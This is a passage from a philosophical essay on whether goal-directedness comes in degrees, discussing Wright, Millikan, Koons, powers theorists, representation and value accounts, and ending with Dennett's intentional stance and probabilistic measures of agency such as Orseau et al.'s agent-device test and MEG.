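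Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree works only if the clear cases are clear because the tendency is strong, and human behaviour suggests that this isn't the reason. Okasha notes that some people pursue a goal only briefly before turning to something else, and that others change their goal or give up when their first attempt fails. Suppose one burglar tries a door, finds it locked and goes home, while another spends an hour on the lock. The second is much more persistent, but it is just as true that the first was trying to get in. Persistence seems to measure how determined someone is rather than whether they have a goal.

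Measuring persistence also requires knowing what the goal is. Lee and McShea had to decide what a move was supposed to lead towards before they could count it as good or bad. They say that if a bacterium seeks both light and food, an investigator interested in food should treat light as interference, and one interested in light should do the reverse. This is sensible advice for an experiment, but it does not help to decide which of a behaviour's many effects the behaviour is for, since one can calculate a persistence score for any of them.

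Suppose that when the runner on the cold morning runs, he catches the bus 6 times out of 10 and gets warm every time. He isn't running to keep warm at all, but if strength of tendency were the degree of purpose, he would be running more for warmth than for the bus.

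## Requiring that the tendency explain the behaviour

A man running for a bus warms up more reliably than he catches it, but warmth has nothing to do with why he runs. The second clause of Charles Taylor and Wright's formula requires that behaviour occur because it tends to bring about its goal, which excludes warmth as the goal of his running. A defender can use this condition to argue that the strength of a tendency hardly matters, since even a weak tendency gives behaviour a purpose if it explains why the behaviour occurs.

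Koons describes a test for this condition. It starts with everything that caused the behaviour, including general facts about what causes what. We then "delete" the fact that such behaviour tends to bring about G, and ask whether what remains would still be enough to cause the behaviour. The runner's reasons for running all remain without the fact that running warms the body, so warmth is a side effect. Mere correlations fail the first clause. The sun rises soon after the cock crows every day, but crowing does nothing to cause the sunrise.

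The condition also seems to exclude the marble. If every bowl had a hole halfway down its side, so that marbles never reached the bottom, they would still start to roll. But if diving at pigeons had never led to a catch, falcons would probably not dive at them.

One explanation of the marble's position mentions where it ends up. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, discusses such explanations, which the philosopher Elliott Sober called equilibrium explanations. Sober's example is R. A. Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females. Whenever one sex is rarer, parents who produce more of it have an advantage, so the ratio moves back towards one to one wherever it started. Likewise, the marble lies at the bottom because it would have ended up there from anywhere in the bowl. This explains where the marble comes to rest, but its weight and the slope beneath it explain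 why it rolls.

### Rare successes

Nearly all sperm cells fail to reach an egg, but the rare successes in earlier generations explain why sperm swim. Men produce sperm that swim because they inherited the means to do so from ancestors whose sperm reached eggs by swimming.

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) bases a general account of purpose on histories like this one. Roughly, an organ or an instinctive behaviour has F as its "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier ones that did F, and it exists because they did F. The account does not require a minimum success rate. Millikan notes that the typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate, and that the typical distraction display may fail to draw a predator away.

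Her criticism of Wright is an early statement of the threshold problem. She asks how strong a tendency has to be to count as one, and how anyone could decide this except arbitrarily. She thinks the mistake comes from starting with successful behaviour and then loosening the definition to include failures. Verbs like "catch" imply success, but "stalk", "flee" and "hunt" do not. A falcon that hunts and catches nothing is still clearly hunting, but a definition that starts from catching makes it look like a doubtful case.

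Natural selection can make even a very weak tendency explain a behaviour. Suppose some moths drop to the ground when they hear a bat, and dropping raises their chance of surviving the encounter from 50% to 51%. If every moth meets one bat before it breeds, and offspring behave as their parents did, the ratio of droppers to other moths grows in each generation by a factor of

*0.51 / 0.50 = 1.02*.

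After 100 generations the ratio is about 7 times what it was, and after 500 it is about 20,000 times. Nearly all the moths now drop, and they do so because dropping saves moths, even though it saves one in only 1 encounter out of 100.

### Past successes or general facts

This explanation relies on what happened to earlier moths. Millikan holds that it must, because only past successes can cause present behaviour. Wright rejected this reading in his discussion of organs, denying that explaining a thing's presence by what it does is just a way of referring to what similar things did earlier. Millikan replies that Wright does not explain how a truth about the present case could cause something else to be true at the same time.

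Millikan finds a different problem in Wright's account of behaviour. She argues that it lets us say an animal acts because its behaviour tends to bring about G whenever there is a strong match between what the animal is disposed to do and what tends to bring about G. The match would then be both the evidence for the explanation and all that the explanation amounts to. Millikan agrees that such a match is good evidence, but she thinks it is evidence of a certain kind of history.

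Koons defends Wright by treating the tendency of wings to produce flight as a timeless fact about what causes what, rather than a fact about the present case. He argues that such facts can help to cause particular events. Winged birds survived in the past partly because wings produce flight, and without that fact the other causes are not enough to account for their survival. The fact is therefore a cause of their survival and, through it, of the wings of birds today.

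This answers Millikan's charge that Wright's "because" makes no sense, but it still relies on history. The fact that umbrellas keep off rain is also timeless, but it doesn't make falcons carry them. Something has to connect a general fact to a particular animal, and in Koons's example past survival does so. Koons calls the connection through natural selection "indirect and retrospective". He and Millikan will therefore usually agree about what an evolved behaviour is for, but they disagree about whether the tendency is itself one of the causes.

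Nahas offers another reading of Wright, in which the goal itself explains the behaviour and no causal account can replace this explanation. Wright did write that statements about purpose cannot be translated into causal ones. If this reading is right, Millikan's demand for a cause is irrelevant. But then the formula no longer defines purpose in other terms, as the system-property theorists hoped to do, because applying it requires already understanding explanation by goals.

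History can also help us choose the circumstances in which to judge a tendency. A mouse is disposed to run from a cat, but not under water or without oxygen, so we have to specify normal conditions. Millikan argues that these can't be the average conditions mice are in. If someone threw every mouse except one, called Amos, into outer space, Amos's main disposition under "normal" conditions would be to explode. She proposes something like the conditions in which the dispositions of mice actually helped them survive. A critic could then test the falcon over open ground and leave out the cellar, without having to make the same allowance for the marble, which has no such history.

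### Behaviour performed for the first time

Millikan's account explains functions by past successes, but it also covers much new behaviour. A falcon may make a turn that no falcon has made before. If the falcon's brain has the function of catching prey by producing suitable turns, the new turn has what she calls a derived function, which is also to catch prey. New tools get their functions in a similar way. Koons objects that, on her account, a newly designed widget would have no function until its success led people to make copies. Derived functions seem to answer this objection, and Millikan says that a can opener built on an entirely new principle may be a can opener even if it doesn't work.

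The difficult case is behaviour that has no suitable history. Suppose a chance mutation makes a moth's wings stop when it hears a bat, so that it is the first moth to drop at the sound. On Millikan's account, the first drop has no purpose unless some older mechanism in the moth had the function of producing it. Koons's timeless fact does not help, because even without the fact that dropping saves moths, the mutation and the sound of the bat are enough to make this moth drop. Its drop tends to save it but does not occur because of that tendency, so on either reading it is not for the sake of escape.

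Millikan accepts the even stranger result that if a molecule-for-molecule double of a person came together by accident, its heart would have no function, and it would have no purpose in scratching an itch. She compares the double to fool's gold, which has the features people use to recognise gold but not its underlying nature. She means her definition to identify what purpose is in the actual world, as chemists identify water with H₂O, so she does not think imaginary cases can refute it.

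Koons would rather avoid this result. He imagines a "swamp-bird" that forms spontaneously and flies as well as any other bird, and he wants to say that its wings are for flying. He therefore proposes that a feature has a function if something with the same internal organisation is more likely than not to have arisen in a way that would give the feature that function. Things organised like birds almost always come from a line of birds, so the swamp-bird's wings are for flying. A stone shaped like a crude arrowhead is not for anything, because the chance that such a shape forms by accident is not negligible.

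Koons makes the same argument about the first sperm and eggs. Neither could do its job before the other existed, but he thinks the first ones already had their functions, because something organised in that way is far more likely to be a successful descendant than a new mutant. Millikan could answer that the first sperm cells reached eggs but did not yet have the function of reaching them.

On Koons's proposal, if the first moth has a purpose in dropping, it is because moths like it will probably have successful ancestors. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that a moth with this wiring inherited it from moths that were saved by dropping. The first drop then has a purpose. If the mutation arises often and usually dies out within a generation or two, the probability might be 0.4, and an identical drop would have no purpose. One half is a natural threshold because it separates the likely from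 the unlikely, but it is still a cutoff on something that varies by degree. Whether a moth's behaviour has a purpose would also depend on how often other moths mutate.

### Ice in a crevice and a harmful gene

A behaviour or state can satisfy both clauses and still seem to have no purpose. Koons credits the philosopher Anil Gupta with a case in which ice in a rock crevice keeps the crevice open. The ice is there because it keeps the crevice open, so the formula implies that the ice is there for the sake of keeping the crevice open. Koons adds the case of a stream that flows fast enough to keep its channel free of silt. Silt would slow the water, so the stream flows fast partly because fast flow tends to prevent silt. Making the first clause stricter would not exclude either case, since both tendencies could be arbitrarily strong.

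Garson describes a similar problem in which the sounds a heart makes alert a doctor to a dangerous condition, and the doctor saves the patient. The sounds now partly explain why the heart is still there, but it would be odd to conclude that this heart has acquired the function of making them.

Koons also discusses a case from Alvin Plantinga. A Nazi-like regime introduces a mutation into a minority it hates. The mutation makes people nearly blind and makes trying to see painful. The regime tests people's vision and gradually kills the members of the minority who lack the mutation. The mutation is now common because it damages vision, but Koons thinks it would be odd to say that damaging vision is its function. This case is less convincing than the ice. The regime spread the mutation to cause harm, and causing harm can be a purpose, as it is for a landmine. The mistake seems to lie in attributing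 the purpose to the people who carry the mutation rather than to the regime.

Millikan's account excludes the ice and the stream, because neither is a copy of earlier ice or water. It does not obviously exclude the gene, which is a copy and exists because earlier copies damaged people's sight.

Koons deals with all these cases by requiring harmony. Suppose we list everything about a thing that satisfies the formula. An item on the list harmonises with the rest if its success makes many of the others more likely to succeed and does not make most of them significantly less likely to. Koons counts an item as a real function only if it contributes to a mostly harmonious whole and things of that kind exist partly because of the harmony. The gene fails this test because poor sight interferes with much of what a human body does, and ice fails because it has no such system of functions.

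The words "many", "most" and "significantly" introduce new unspecified amounts. The requirement may also exclude too much. Nahas mentions that salmon, which die as a result of swimming upriver to spawn, are a difficulty for theories on which every goal helps an organism stay alive. They are also a difficulty for Koons, because a salmon swims upriver in order to spawn even though it will soon stop breathing and fleeing from bears if it succeeds.

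Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, proposes a different addition to historical theories of function, a clause about contributing to a goal. The clause is meant to stop these theories from ascribing too many or too few functions, and to let a trait lose its function through evolution. Koons had complained that on Millikan's account the sightless eyes of cave fish are still for seeing. The clause may improve a theory of functions, but a theory of goals would be circular if it used the clause.

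### Nissen's objections

Wright thought that people extend the language of goals by metaphor from human action to animals and machines, and that the metaphor carries over the idea that behaviour occurs because of its consequences. Nissen (1983), in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, denies that intentional human action occurs because of its consequences. If Nissen is right, the metaphor cannot carry that idea over to animals and machines. Nissen also disputes Wright's assumption that the extended language no longer refers to purpose.

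Rain dances support the first of these objections. People may dance in order to make it rain, although dancing has no tendency to bring rain. They dance because they believe it brings rain, and they would dance just the same if the belief were true. Even when such a belief is true, as with the runner and the bus, the belief still seems to be what makes the person act. The fact that running gets people to bus stops can help explain why the runner believes it. But then the explanation needs a belief, and a formula that also covers sperm cells cannot require one, because sperm cells have no beliefs.

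Nissen also argues that, for nonhuman behaviour, Wright's account still faces the threat of causes that come after their effects. Garson shows that a historical theory avoids this problem because earlier things of the same type produced the effect, and the present ones exist as a result. Millikan can give this answer, and Koons can reply that timeless facts do not come later than anything. Wright is more vulnerable to the objection because he rejected the historical reading without working out an alternative.

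The last objection is that Wright cannot account for "unrequired behavior directed toward impossible goals". The word "unrequired" matters because Wright used "tends to bring about" to stand for a family of phrases, which according to Millikan include "is required to bring about" and "is in some way appropriate for bringing about". Hobbes could not have squared the circle without drawing some lines, so one might say that drawing was required. But no particular line was required, and none tended to bring about a solution, even though he drew each line in order to find one. The word "appropriate" would cover these lines, but it seems to mean little more than "suitable for that purpose".

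### How much of the explanation?

If the explanation condition excludes most of the unwanted cases, the first clause can be read weakly, so that behaviour only has to make its outcome more likely. A stricter theory of causation would again require a numerical threshold. Koons considers requiring that a cause raise the probability of its effect above a fixed level, "say 90%", or simply that it raise the probability. He objects to both because adding further facts can reverse the result. For example, swimming raises a sperm cell's chance of reaching an egg, but swimming when the egg is behind it does not. He prefers to set no percentage and to require that a cause raise the probability robustly, meaning that it still does so when we add any of the other facts of the situation.

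His formal theory, however, replaces probability with a simpler condition. One type of event causes another only if it "nearly always" leads to it in the relevant cases, which can mean in all but an infinitesimal proportion of them. By this standard, swimming does not cause sperm cells to reach eggs. Koons does define each connection relative to a background, which for birds' wings includes the features of the environment that make successful reproduction possible. If we included everything that a successful sperm cell needed, such as a clear path and no faster rival, swimming would nearly always succeed. But then we could also include the winning numbers in the background of a lottery ticket. The "no obstacles" proviso has the same problem, because any tendency is strong if the background includes enough of what it needs to succeed.

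Even with the weak first clause, we can ask how much of the explanation a tendency has to supply. Suppose lizards bask on high rocks, and basking has spread because it warms them and lets them see prey. If warmth accounts for 60% of the advantage and seeing prey for 40%, basking seems to have both purposes. If the shares are 99.9% and 0.1%, it is less clear whether it has both. Counting every contribution would give behaviour and organs too many purposes. For example, some patients whose heart sounds alerted a doctor must have later had children, so heart sounds have contributed very slightly to the existence of hearts today.

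Two effects of a behaviour may not have separate shares in explaining it. If basking helped only lizards that were both warm enough to run and high enough to see an insect, neither warmth nor height would have been an advantage without the other. There would then be no way to say how much each contributed, just as there is no way to say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its length.

We still have to draw a line somewhere, but this scale orders the falcon, the runner and the marble correctly, which success rates did not. Catching prey explains most or all of why falcons dive at pigeons, while warmth explains none of why the runner runs and reaching the bottom explains none of why the marble rolls. A line anywhere in the middle gets these cases right. Doubtful cases, such as the lizard's view of its prey, lie between them, just as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not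 bald. But keeping the channel clear may explain the stream's fast flow as fully as catching prey explains the falcon's dive, in which case no line would separate the stream from the falcon.

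## Grounding the goal in a power, a representation or a good

A high temperature is evidence of an infection. Doctors need some idea of how high a temperature is worrying, but the cut-off they choose doesn't determine who has an infection. Tendencies might be related to purpose in the same way. If something else gives the falcon's attacks their goal, and its tendency to catch pigeons is only evidence of that goal, then a threshold for the strength of the tendency affects how confident an observer should be that the attacks have a goal, but not whether they have one.

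Philosophers have tried to ground a system's goal in its powers, in a representation inside it, or in the value of the outcome. Any of these would have to determine what the goal is even when the behaviour fails to achieve it, without needing a threshold of its own.

### Dispositions as states directed at an end

A power is a disposition understood as a real, irreducible property that is directed at its manifestation. Tugby contrasts this with the view that properties such as mass do nothing by themselves, and that separate laws of nature determine how things with mass behave. For powers theorists, having mass involves being disposed to attract other bodies. On this view, conditionals about what a thing would do are true because of its powers.

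Kroll (2017), in *Teleological Dispositions*, identifies every disposition with a state of this kind:

*To be disposed to M when C is to be in a state directed at the end that one Ms when C.*

Here M is a type of event and C a condition. A glass disposed to break when struck is in a state directed at the end that it breaks when struck. This does not mean that the glass wants to break, or that breaking is its goal or function. Kroll thinks there is a wider kind of direction towards an end, which events under way also have. If Steve is driving to Boston, his drive is directed at his having reached Boston. The expansion of the universe is directed at further expansion, although the universe has no such goal.

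Finks and antidotes caused trouble for conditional definitions because a disposition can fail to show itself even when its condition holds. Kroll deals with them by asking whether anything activated the disposition. If someone drops a vase in bubble wrap, the wrapping may keep the vase's disposition to break from becoming active at all. A poison that has begun to damage the organs is already active, even if an antidote later saves the patient. Once a disposition is active, either M happens at once or a process directed at M begins. Such processes obey a conditional:

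*If a process is directed at an end, then, because it is so directed, the end would come about if the process continued without interruption.*

This resembles the "no obstacles" proviso, which was trivial when it was part of a definition. Kroll agrees that such clauses usually avoid the problem, but he defends this one with an argument from Stephen Makin's work on Aristotle. A process with an end has a special stage at which it is complete, so it makes sense to say that something interrupted it before then. The conditional follows from the direction of the process and does not define that direction. If no process in the marble is directed at leaving its bowl, there is none to interrupt when the marble stays put.

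### A disposition that hardly ever shows itself

Kroll also argues against requiring any particular success rate. The processor in his computer is disposed to overheat when it runs a lot of demanding tasks, so the computer has a heat sink and fans, which almost always keep it cool. Other computers with such a processor would have cooling too, because anyone clever enough to build the processor would normally realise that it needed cooling. So the processor overheats in very few of the relevant possible cases, even though it is disposed to overheat.

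This is a problem for Manley and Wasserman, who hold that a thing has a disposition only if it would manifest it in a suitable proportion of cases. They could reply that a processor with fans is not disposed to overheat, but Kroll thinks this confuses the processor with the computer. They could also give more weight to cases without fans, but they would then have to justify the weighting, just as those who appeal to normal conditions have to say which conditions are normal.

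If the processor example works, a disposition can be present at almost any success rate, so the falcon's succeeding only 1 time in 10 is no reason to deny that it is disposed to catch pigeons. Differences of degree can also be differences in what things are disposed to do. Kroll suggests that a very fragile glass is disposed to break when struck lightly, and a less fragile one only when struck hard. Similarly, a good falcon might be disposed to catch fast pigeons and a poor one only slow pigeons, and the poor one need not be any less directed at its end.

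The conditional about uninterrupted processes is harder to apply when failure comes from a lack of skill. The darts player who hits the bullseye with 1 throw in 20 usually misses even when nobody disturbs her and the dart flies freely. On Kroll's view, if her throws are directed at the bullseye, something must interrupt the 19 that miss. Small errors in her hand movements could count as interruptions, but the only reason to call them that is that they make her miss.

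### Plastic and persistent powers

If all dispositions are directed at ends, then so is an electron's disposition to repel other electrons. Tugby reserves "goal" for the ends of powers that are plastic and persistent and belong to complex systems. A homing missile turns back towards its target if something pushes it off course. A marble rolling across the floor does not return to its original line after a push, so its power to roll has an end but not a goal.

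This directly answers the problem of failure, because the goal is whatever the system's characteristic plastic and persistent powers are directed at, whether or not the system ever reaches it. Ehring's bird, which usually only wounds its prey, can still have the power to kill if it has the right anatomy and psychology and something regularly interferes.

However, Tugby still has to say how plastic and persistent a power must be. He admits that with a low threshold, "most or even all powers might be regarded as goal-directed", and notes that the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright seems happy to accept this. He is inclined to accept goals even where plasticity and persistence are fairly low, and leaves the exact cut-off for later discussion. The marble on the floor is an easy case for him, but the marble in the bowl does return after a push, so its power to reach the bottom has a goal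 unless the requirement of complexity excludes it.

On this view even electrons are directed at ends, so the threshold now only separates one kind of end from another. It therefore matters less if the threshold's exact position is arbitrary, as with the line between hills and mountains. But we wanted to know whether the falcon acts for the sake of an end in a way that the marble does not, and on this view both have powers directed at ends.

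### Whether "directed at" explains or restates

Molière mocked doctors who say that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Saying that a falcon attacks pigeons because it has a power directed at catching them may be no more informative. Tugby reports a similar complaint from Manley and Wasserman, who say that Kroll's notion of direction is no better understood than that of a disposition.

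Kroll can reply that his account explains why certain conditionals are true, since what a thing would do should depend on what it is like. If an electron's charge is a basic property, there may be no deeper fact about the electron to explain how it would behave, and a state directed at that behaviour could explain it. This reply is weaker for falcons, because their nerves and muscles already explain much of what they would do. Tugby argues that powers of whole systems can be explanatory even when they depend on smaller parts, since nobody could explain the function of the thymus by describing the movements of its electrons. That is a good reason to study whole organs and organisms, but an explanation at that level can cite the falcon's eyesight and hunger without mentioning a power directed at pigeons.

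The philosopher David Armstrong raises a further puzzle about how anything can point towards an event that never happens. A lump of salt that never gets wet is soluble, but it never dissolves, so there is no event for its solubility to point to. Tugby answers that the power is directed at a type of event, dissolving in general, and that types exist even if they never have an instance. This identifies the salt's end but doesn't explain why its state is directed at dissolving rather than at some other type of event.

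Scheffler's cat has a power to catch mice and a power to drink cream, but its crouching is directed only at a mouse. A power can be latent, like that of a missile in storage, so Tugby might say that the cat's power to catch mice is active and its power to drink cream is latent. But in Kroll's theory, a disposition cannot become active until its condition holds. If the condition is that a mouse comes out, nothing has activated the disposition, because the hole is empty. If the condition is that the cat is hungry and near a mousehole, the disposition can be active, but the cat could then crouch for a week without interruption and still not catch a mouse. The conditional that the cat catches a mouse if nothing interrupts it would then be false, unless the lack of a mouse counted as an interruption.

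One of Kroll's own examples suggests a different description. Mary, a very bad swimmer, believes she must swim across the Atlantic to save her soul. She swims for an hour and drowns. Kroll says that she was trying to swim across the ocean but was not swimming across it. Similarly, the cat might be trying to catch a mouse although no catching is in progress. But a goal is what one is trying to achieve, and Mary's was to reach the far shore. An account of what is in progress doesn't explain what made that her goal.

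### Representations of the goal

Mary's goal was the far shore because that was the place she had in mind. Fred Adams (1979) and R. J. Faber (1986) extended this idea to machines. As Tugby explains their view, a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal state, which determines what the goal is even when the behaviour fails. The representation also removes the need for a signal from the target. In Adams's version, the feedback comes from the representation, so the target need not exist.

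Adams's example is a thermostat, in which the position of the dial represents the target temperature. Suppose someone sets the dial to 20°C in a house where the boiler can never warm the room above 14°C. The thermostat's goal is still 20°C, because that is where the dial is set, even though its success rate is zero. The account therefore needs no threshold for success. It also works for the darts player, who has the bullseye in mind on every throw, and for Hobbes, who could think about squaring the circle although nobody could do it.

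It is less clear what makes the dial represent 20°C. If someone takes the knob off and puts it back slightly crooked, it might point to 20 while the thermostat keeps the room at 18°C. If the printed number fixes the goal, the goal depends on the people who make and read the dial. Tugby points out that the representation was supposed to belong to the thermostat itself, whatever anyone reads from it. We could say instead that this position represents 18°C because the thermostat tends to keep the room at that temperature. But then the tendency determines what the dial represents, although the representation was supposed to determine the goal.

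If the dial represents a temperature, the thermostat's bimetallic strip seems to represent one too, namely the current temperature rather than the goal. The dial represents the goal because the thermostat works to bring about the temperature on the dial by running the boiler, and "works to bring about" is the kind of phrase the account was meant to explain. According to Tugby, Ehring also argued that the representation strategy leads to circularity.

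Woodfield thought that talk of representation in such machines was only a metaphor. Tugby agrees that such talk is hard to take literally, since representing something that doesn't exist seems to require intentionality, the "aboutness" that thoughts have. Many philosophers believe that only minds have intentionality, and the notion may itself be purposive.

George Molnar argued in 2003 that physical powers have intentionality, as minds do. Just as someone can think about unicorns although none exist, salt can be disposed to dissolve even if it never does. According to Tugby, most powers theorists would accept a loose similarity, but few have held that powers literally have intentionality. Kroll accepts that a child's belief that Santa brings presents is about Santa, but says that a vase's disposition to break is not about breaking and does not represent it. Even if Molnar were right, intentionality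 would not distinguish the thermostat from the marble, because electrons would have it too.

### How much structure counts as representing

Devices can be ordered, from most to least, by how much in them seems to stand for the goal. A missile might store a picture of its target and compare it with its camera's view. An ordinary thermostat has only a dial. A sealed thermostat has no dial, only contacts that its maker has fixed to switch at 20°C. The bowl comes last, and its shape determines where the marble comes to rest.

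It is hard to say where in this series representation stops. The sealed thermostat behaves just like an ordinary one set to 20°C, so it would be odd if only the one with a knob had a goal. But if the fixed position of the contacts is enough to represent 20°C, someone could claim that the curve of the bowl represents its lowest point.

This again requires a threshold, but for structure rather than success. Such a threshold correctly ranks the falcon above the marble, because a falcon's brain plausibly contains something that stands for the pigeon, while very little in the bowl could stand for anything. A line drawn between them would leave some cases doubtful, as with baldness, but would get the clear ones right. But a sperm cell has receptors for certain chemicals and nothing that obviously stands for an egg, so a strict standard for representation would exclude sperm cells, which the account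 was supposed to include.

### Outcomes that are good for something

Bedau thinks that a goal-directed system differs from a marble in a bowl in whether its behaviour benefits something, not in its mechanism. He imagines a creature with an organ like a marble in a bowl, which keeps the creature balanced as long as the marble stays at the bottom. The marble moves exactly as an ordinary one would, but its return to the bottom is now good for the creature. Bedau concludes that the organ has a function and is at least part of a goal-directed system. An ordinary marble in a bowl has no goal because its behaviour need not benefit anything.

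He also considers whether the creature's complexity makes the difference. A solar system with many planets, rings and moons can be very complex and contain a part that settles into equilibrium, yet neither the part nor the whole need have a goal, which is a good reason to think that complexity is not enough. The example of the organ, however, may show only that benefit gives the marble a function. The strip in a thermostat has a function but no goal of its own, and the same could be true of a marble that helps a creature to balance.

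Bedau holds that an outcome is good for a thing only if it promotes or is part of the thing's own interests, which do not depend on the value anyone else places on the thing. Water is good for a plant, although the plant has no feelings about water. More water also keeps a whirlpool going in a draining bath, but a whirlpool has no interests, so the water is not good for it. Bedau says that philosophers who think all value comes from the feelings of observers could accept his theory and say the same of purposes. He himself thinks we can find out by investigation whether a plant is healthy.

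This condition appears to distinguish the falcon from ice in a crevice and from a stream that keeps its own channel clear. Koons attributes a similar condition to Woodfield, who required a functional state to contribute to the organism's well-being. Ice and running water have no well-being. Steam engines don't either, but Bedau can include the Watt governor because it benefits the people who use the engine. This makes the governor's goal depend on those people, which the system-property theorists wanted to avoid.

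### Three grades of value

Value can enter the definition in different ways. Koons summarises what Bedau calls three grades of evaluative involvement, which can be put in terms of a behaviour B and an outcome G:

1. B brings about G, and G is good.
2. B occurs because it brings about G, and G is also good.
3. B occurs because it brings about G and because G is good.

A man runs for his bus on a cold morning. Running warms him, and warmth is good for him, so grade 1, the weakest version, wrongly counts warmth as a purpose of his running. Grade 2 does not, because the warmth isn't why he runs.

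Now suppose that a clear channel is good for trout living in the stream. The stream flows fast partly because its fast flow keeps the channel clear, and the clear channel is good for something, so the stream has a purpose under grade 2. It has none under grade 3, because it would flow just as fast if a clear channel were bad for trout. The falcon can satisfy grade 3, since falcons dive at pigeons partly because catching them has kept falcons alive.

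Grade 3 therefore handles these cases best, but according to Koons, Bedau thought biology uses only the first two grades and the third has no legitimate place in modern science. Koons tries to make it legitimate by explaining a thing's good through the harmony he requires among its functions, so that goodness is not an extra force in nature. Since harmony is a matter of degree, some cases are unclear. He places mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply most of their energy, on a vague boundary between belonging to one organism and being its long-established partners.

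Value also helps identify the goal of behaviour that usually fails. Ehring's bird wounds its prey far more often than it kills it, but only the kills feed the bird, so killing is the better candidate for its goal. But a mouse and a bowl of cream would both be good for Scheffler's cat, so value does not determine what its crouching is for.

Bedau says that real goal-directed systems differ in kind, not in degree, from systems that only behave like them. That is true of whether a benefit is present. But the behaviour must also bring about the good outcome, and we can still ask how often it must do so. Since the value condition already excludes the marble, its defenders can set the required tendency very low, as defenders of the explanation condition can.

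### Harmful and pointless goals

A goal can be harmful or pointless. A dog that smells chocolate in a cupboard might nose at the door, climb on a chair when that doesn't work, get the door open and eat the chocolate, which is poisonous to dogs. This behaviour is as plastic and persistent as a falcon's hunt, and its goal is clearly to get the chocolate, but the outcome harms the dog and benefits nobody. Someone waiting for a train might count the tiles on the platform, although neither she nor anyone else gains anything from the total.

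One reply is that the dog's behaviour belongs to a beneficial type, since finding food is usually good for dogs. We must then decide how often outcomes of a type must be good and how broad the type is. Eating food is nearly always good for a dog, but eating chocolate is not. The problem of choosing a comparison class therefore arises for benefits as it did for successes.

Another reply is that getting what one wants is itself a benefit. The dog and the person counting tiles then both satisfy the condition. But "want" is a purpose word, so the account would explain goals by what is good, and what is good by something very like goals. Bedau considers a similar circle, which arises if a thing's good depends on its natural function. He argues that a theory of goals and a theory of the good could still be informative together, with neither concept more basic than the other.

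Even this combination would not cover the weapon that Rosenblueth and Wiener described, which turns out to be organised to kill innocent people. If it benefits nobody, its goal cannot come from the good it does, and it has no wants to satisfy. Yet it pursues its victims as persistently as any missile that works as its designer intended.

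## Measuring goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts behaviour

Someone hiding from Rosenblueth and Wiener's misbuilt weapon would do well to assume that it is trying to kill them, because they could then expect it to go round a wall or wait by the only door, even if they knew nothing about its circuits. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are right to treat a system as having a goal when doing so predicts its behaviour well.

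Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. He described it as interpreting a thing's behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires (quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018, *Agents and Devices*). Orseau, McGill and Legg contrast it with the physical stance, which predicts behaviour from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of.

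Three of Dennett's examples show the difference. Newton's laws predict the curve a stone follows as it falls, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which Orseau and colleagues use the Go program AlphaGo. One part of AlphaGo plays well just by reacting to the current position, without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of that part would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is a very short description.

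This standard seems to rightly rank the falcon above the marble. If we assume the falcon is after the pigeon, we can predict that it will turn left when the pigeon does, and we will usually be right even if the pigeon gets away. We can predict the marble's whole path, including its rocking to and fro, from its weight and the slope of the bowl, but assuming that it wants to be at the bottom lets us predict only where it stops.

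Whether a goal is useful for prediction also depends on who is predicting. Someone who could calculate every signal in the falcon's nerves might be able to predict its behaviour without mentioning pigeons. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on what the observer knows. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about a system's real nature. On that reading, Dennett's standard is about when to talk of goals and leaves open what it is to have one.

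The standard also depends on how well a goal predicts behaviour. A goal can predict behaviour slightly better or much better than the alternatives, so we still need a way to measure the improvement.

### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation of probability. They consider two groups of hypotheses about a system. The agent hypotheses describe it by a goal that it pursues, and the device hypotheses describe it by a rule that links inputs to outputs. If both groups start out equally likely, then after some behaviour

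*P(agent) = A / (A + D)*,

where *A* is the probability that the agent hypotheses together gave to that behaviour, and *D* is the probability that the device hypotheses gave to it.

The test case is a triangle that an experimenter moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Under each agent hypothesis, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons, perhaps with some mistakes. Under each device hypothesis, it reacts only to its last move and to what is in the cell ahead. These two inputs have 24 possible combinations, and the triangle can make any of four moves in response to each, so there are about 280 trillion different devices even without allowing for mistakes.

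Suppose the triangle is already moving up, and makes ten more moves up through empty cells towards a balloon straight ahead, with the other balloons behind it. By their formulas, *A* is about 0.023 and *D* about 0.0035, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 0.87. If the balloon is instead above and to the right, and the triangle makes five moves up and then five to the right, still through empty cells, the probability rises to about 0.93. A device that keeps going when the way is clear explains the straight path fairly well, but it doesn't explain a turn where nothing blocks the way.

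The method can also handle agents that change their minds, as long as they do so rarely, so a burglar who gives up on a locked door can still count as an agent.

A natural threshold would be a probability of one half, above which the agent hypotheses are more likely. But the probability depends on which hypotheses we include and how much weight each starts with. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving simpler hypotheses more weight, by halving the weight for each extra bit needed to describe them. In one version, which also penalises slow computation, they found that everything might look like an agent, because the penalty would count the computation needed to find the best moves for devices but not for agents. To compensate, they propose, for example, counting the length of a goal's description twice, which divides the weight of a 10-bit goal by a further 1,024. A different penalty could turn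 some agents back into devices, and the triangle's behaviour doesn't determine which penalty is right.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, leave out the devices and measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of cells, with cheese at either the left or the right end. The calculation has four steps:

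1. Describe the situation as a set of causes and effects. The position of the cheese affects which way the mouse goes, and both affect whether it gets the cheese.
2. Choose a goal by giving each outcome a value, for example +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for not getting it. This assignment of values is a utility function.
3. For each average value that a mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. The result is a family of models, from a mouse that always finds the cheese, through one that moves at random, to one that always avoids it.
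4. Find the model in this family that best predicts the real mouse, and compare its predictions with random guessing.

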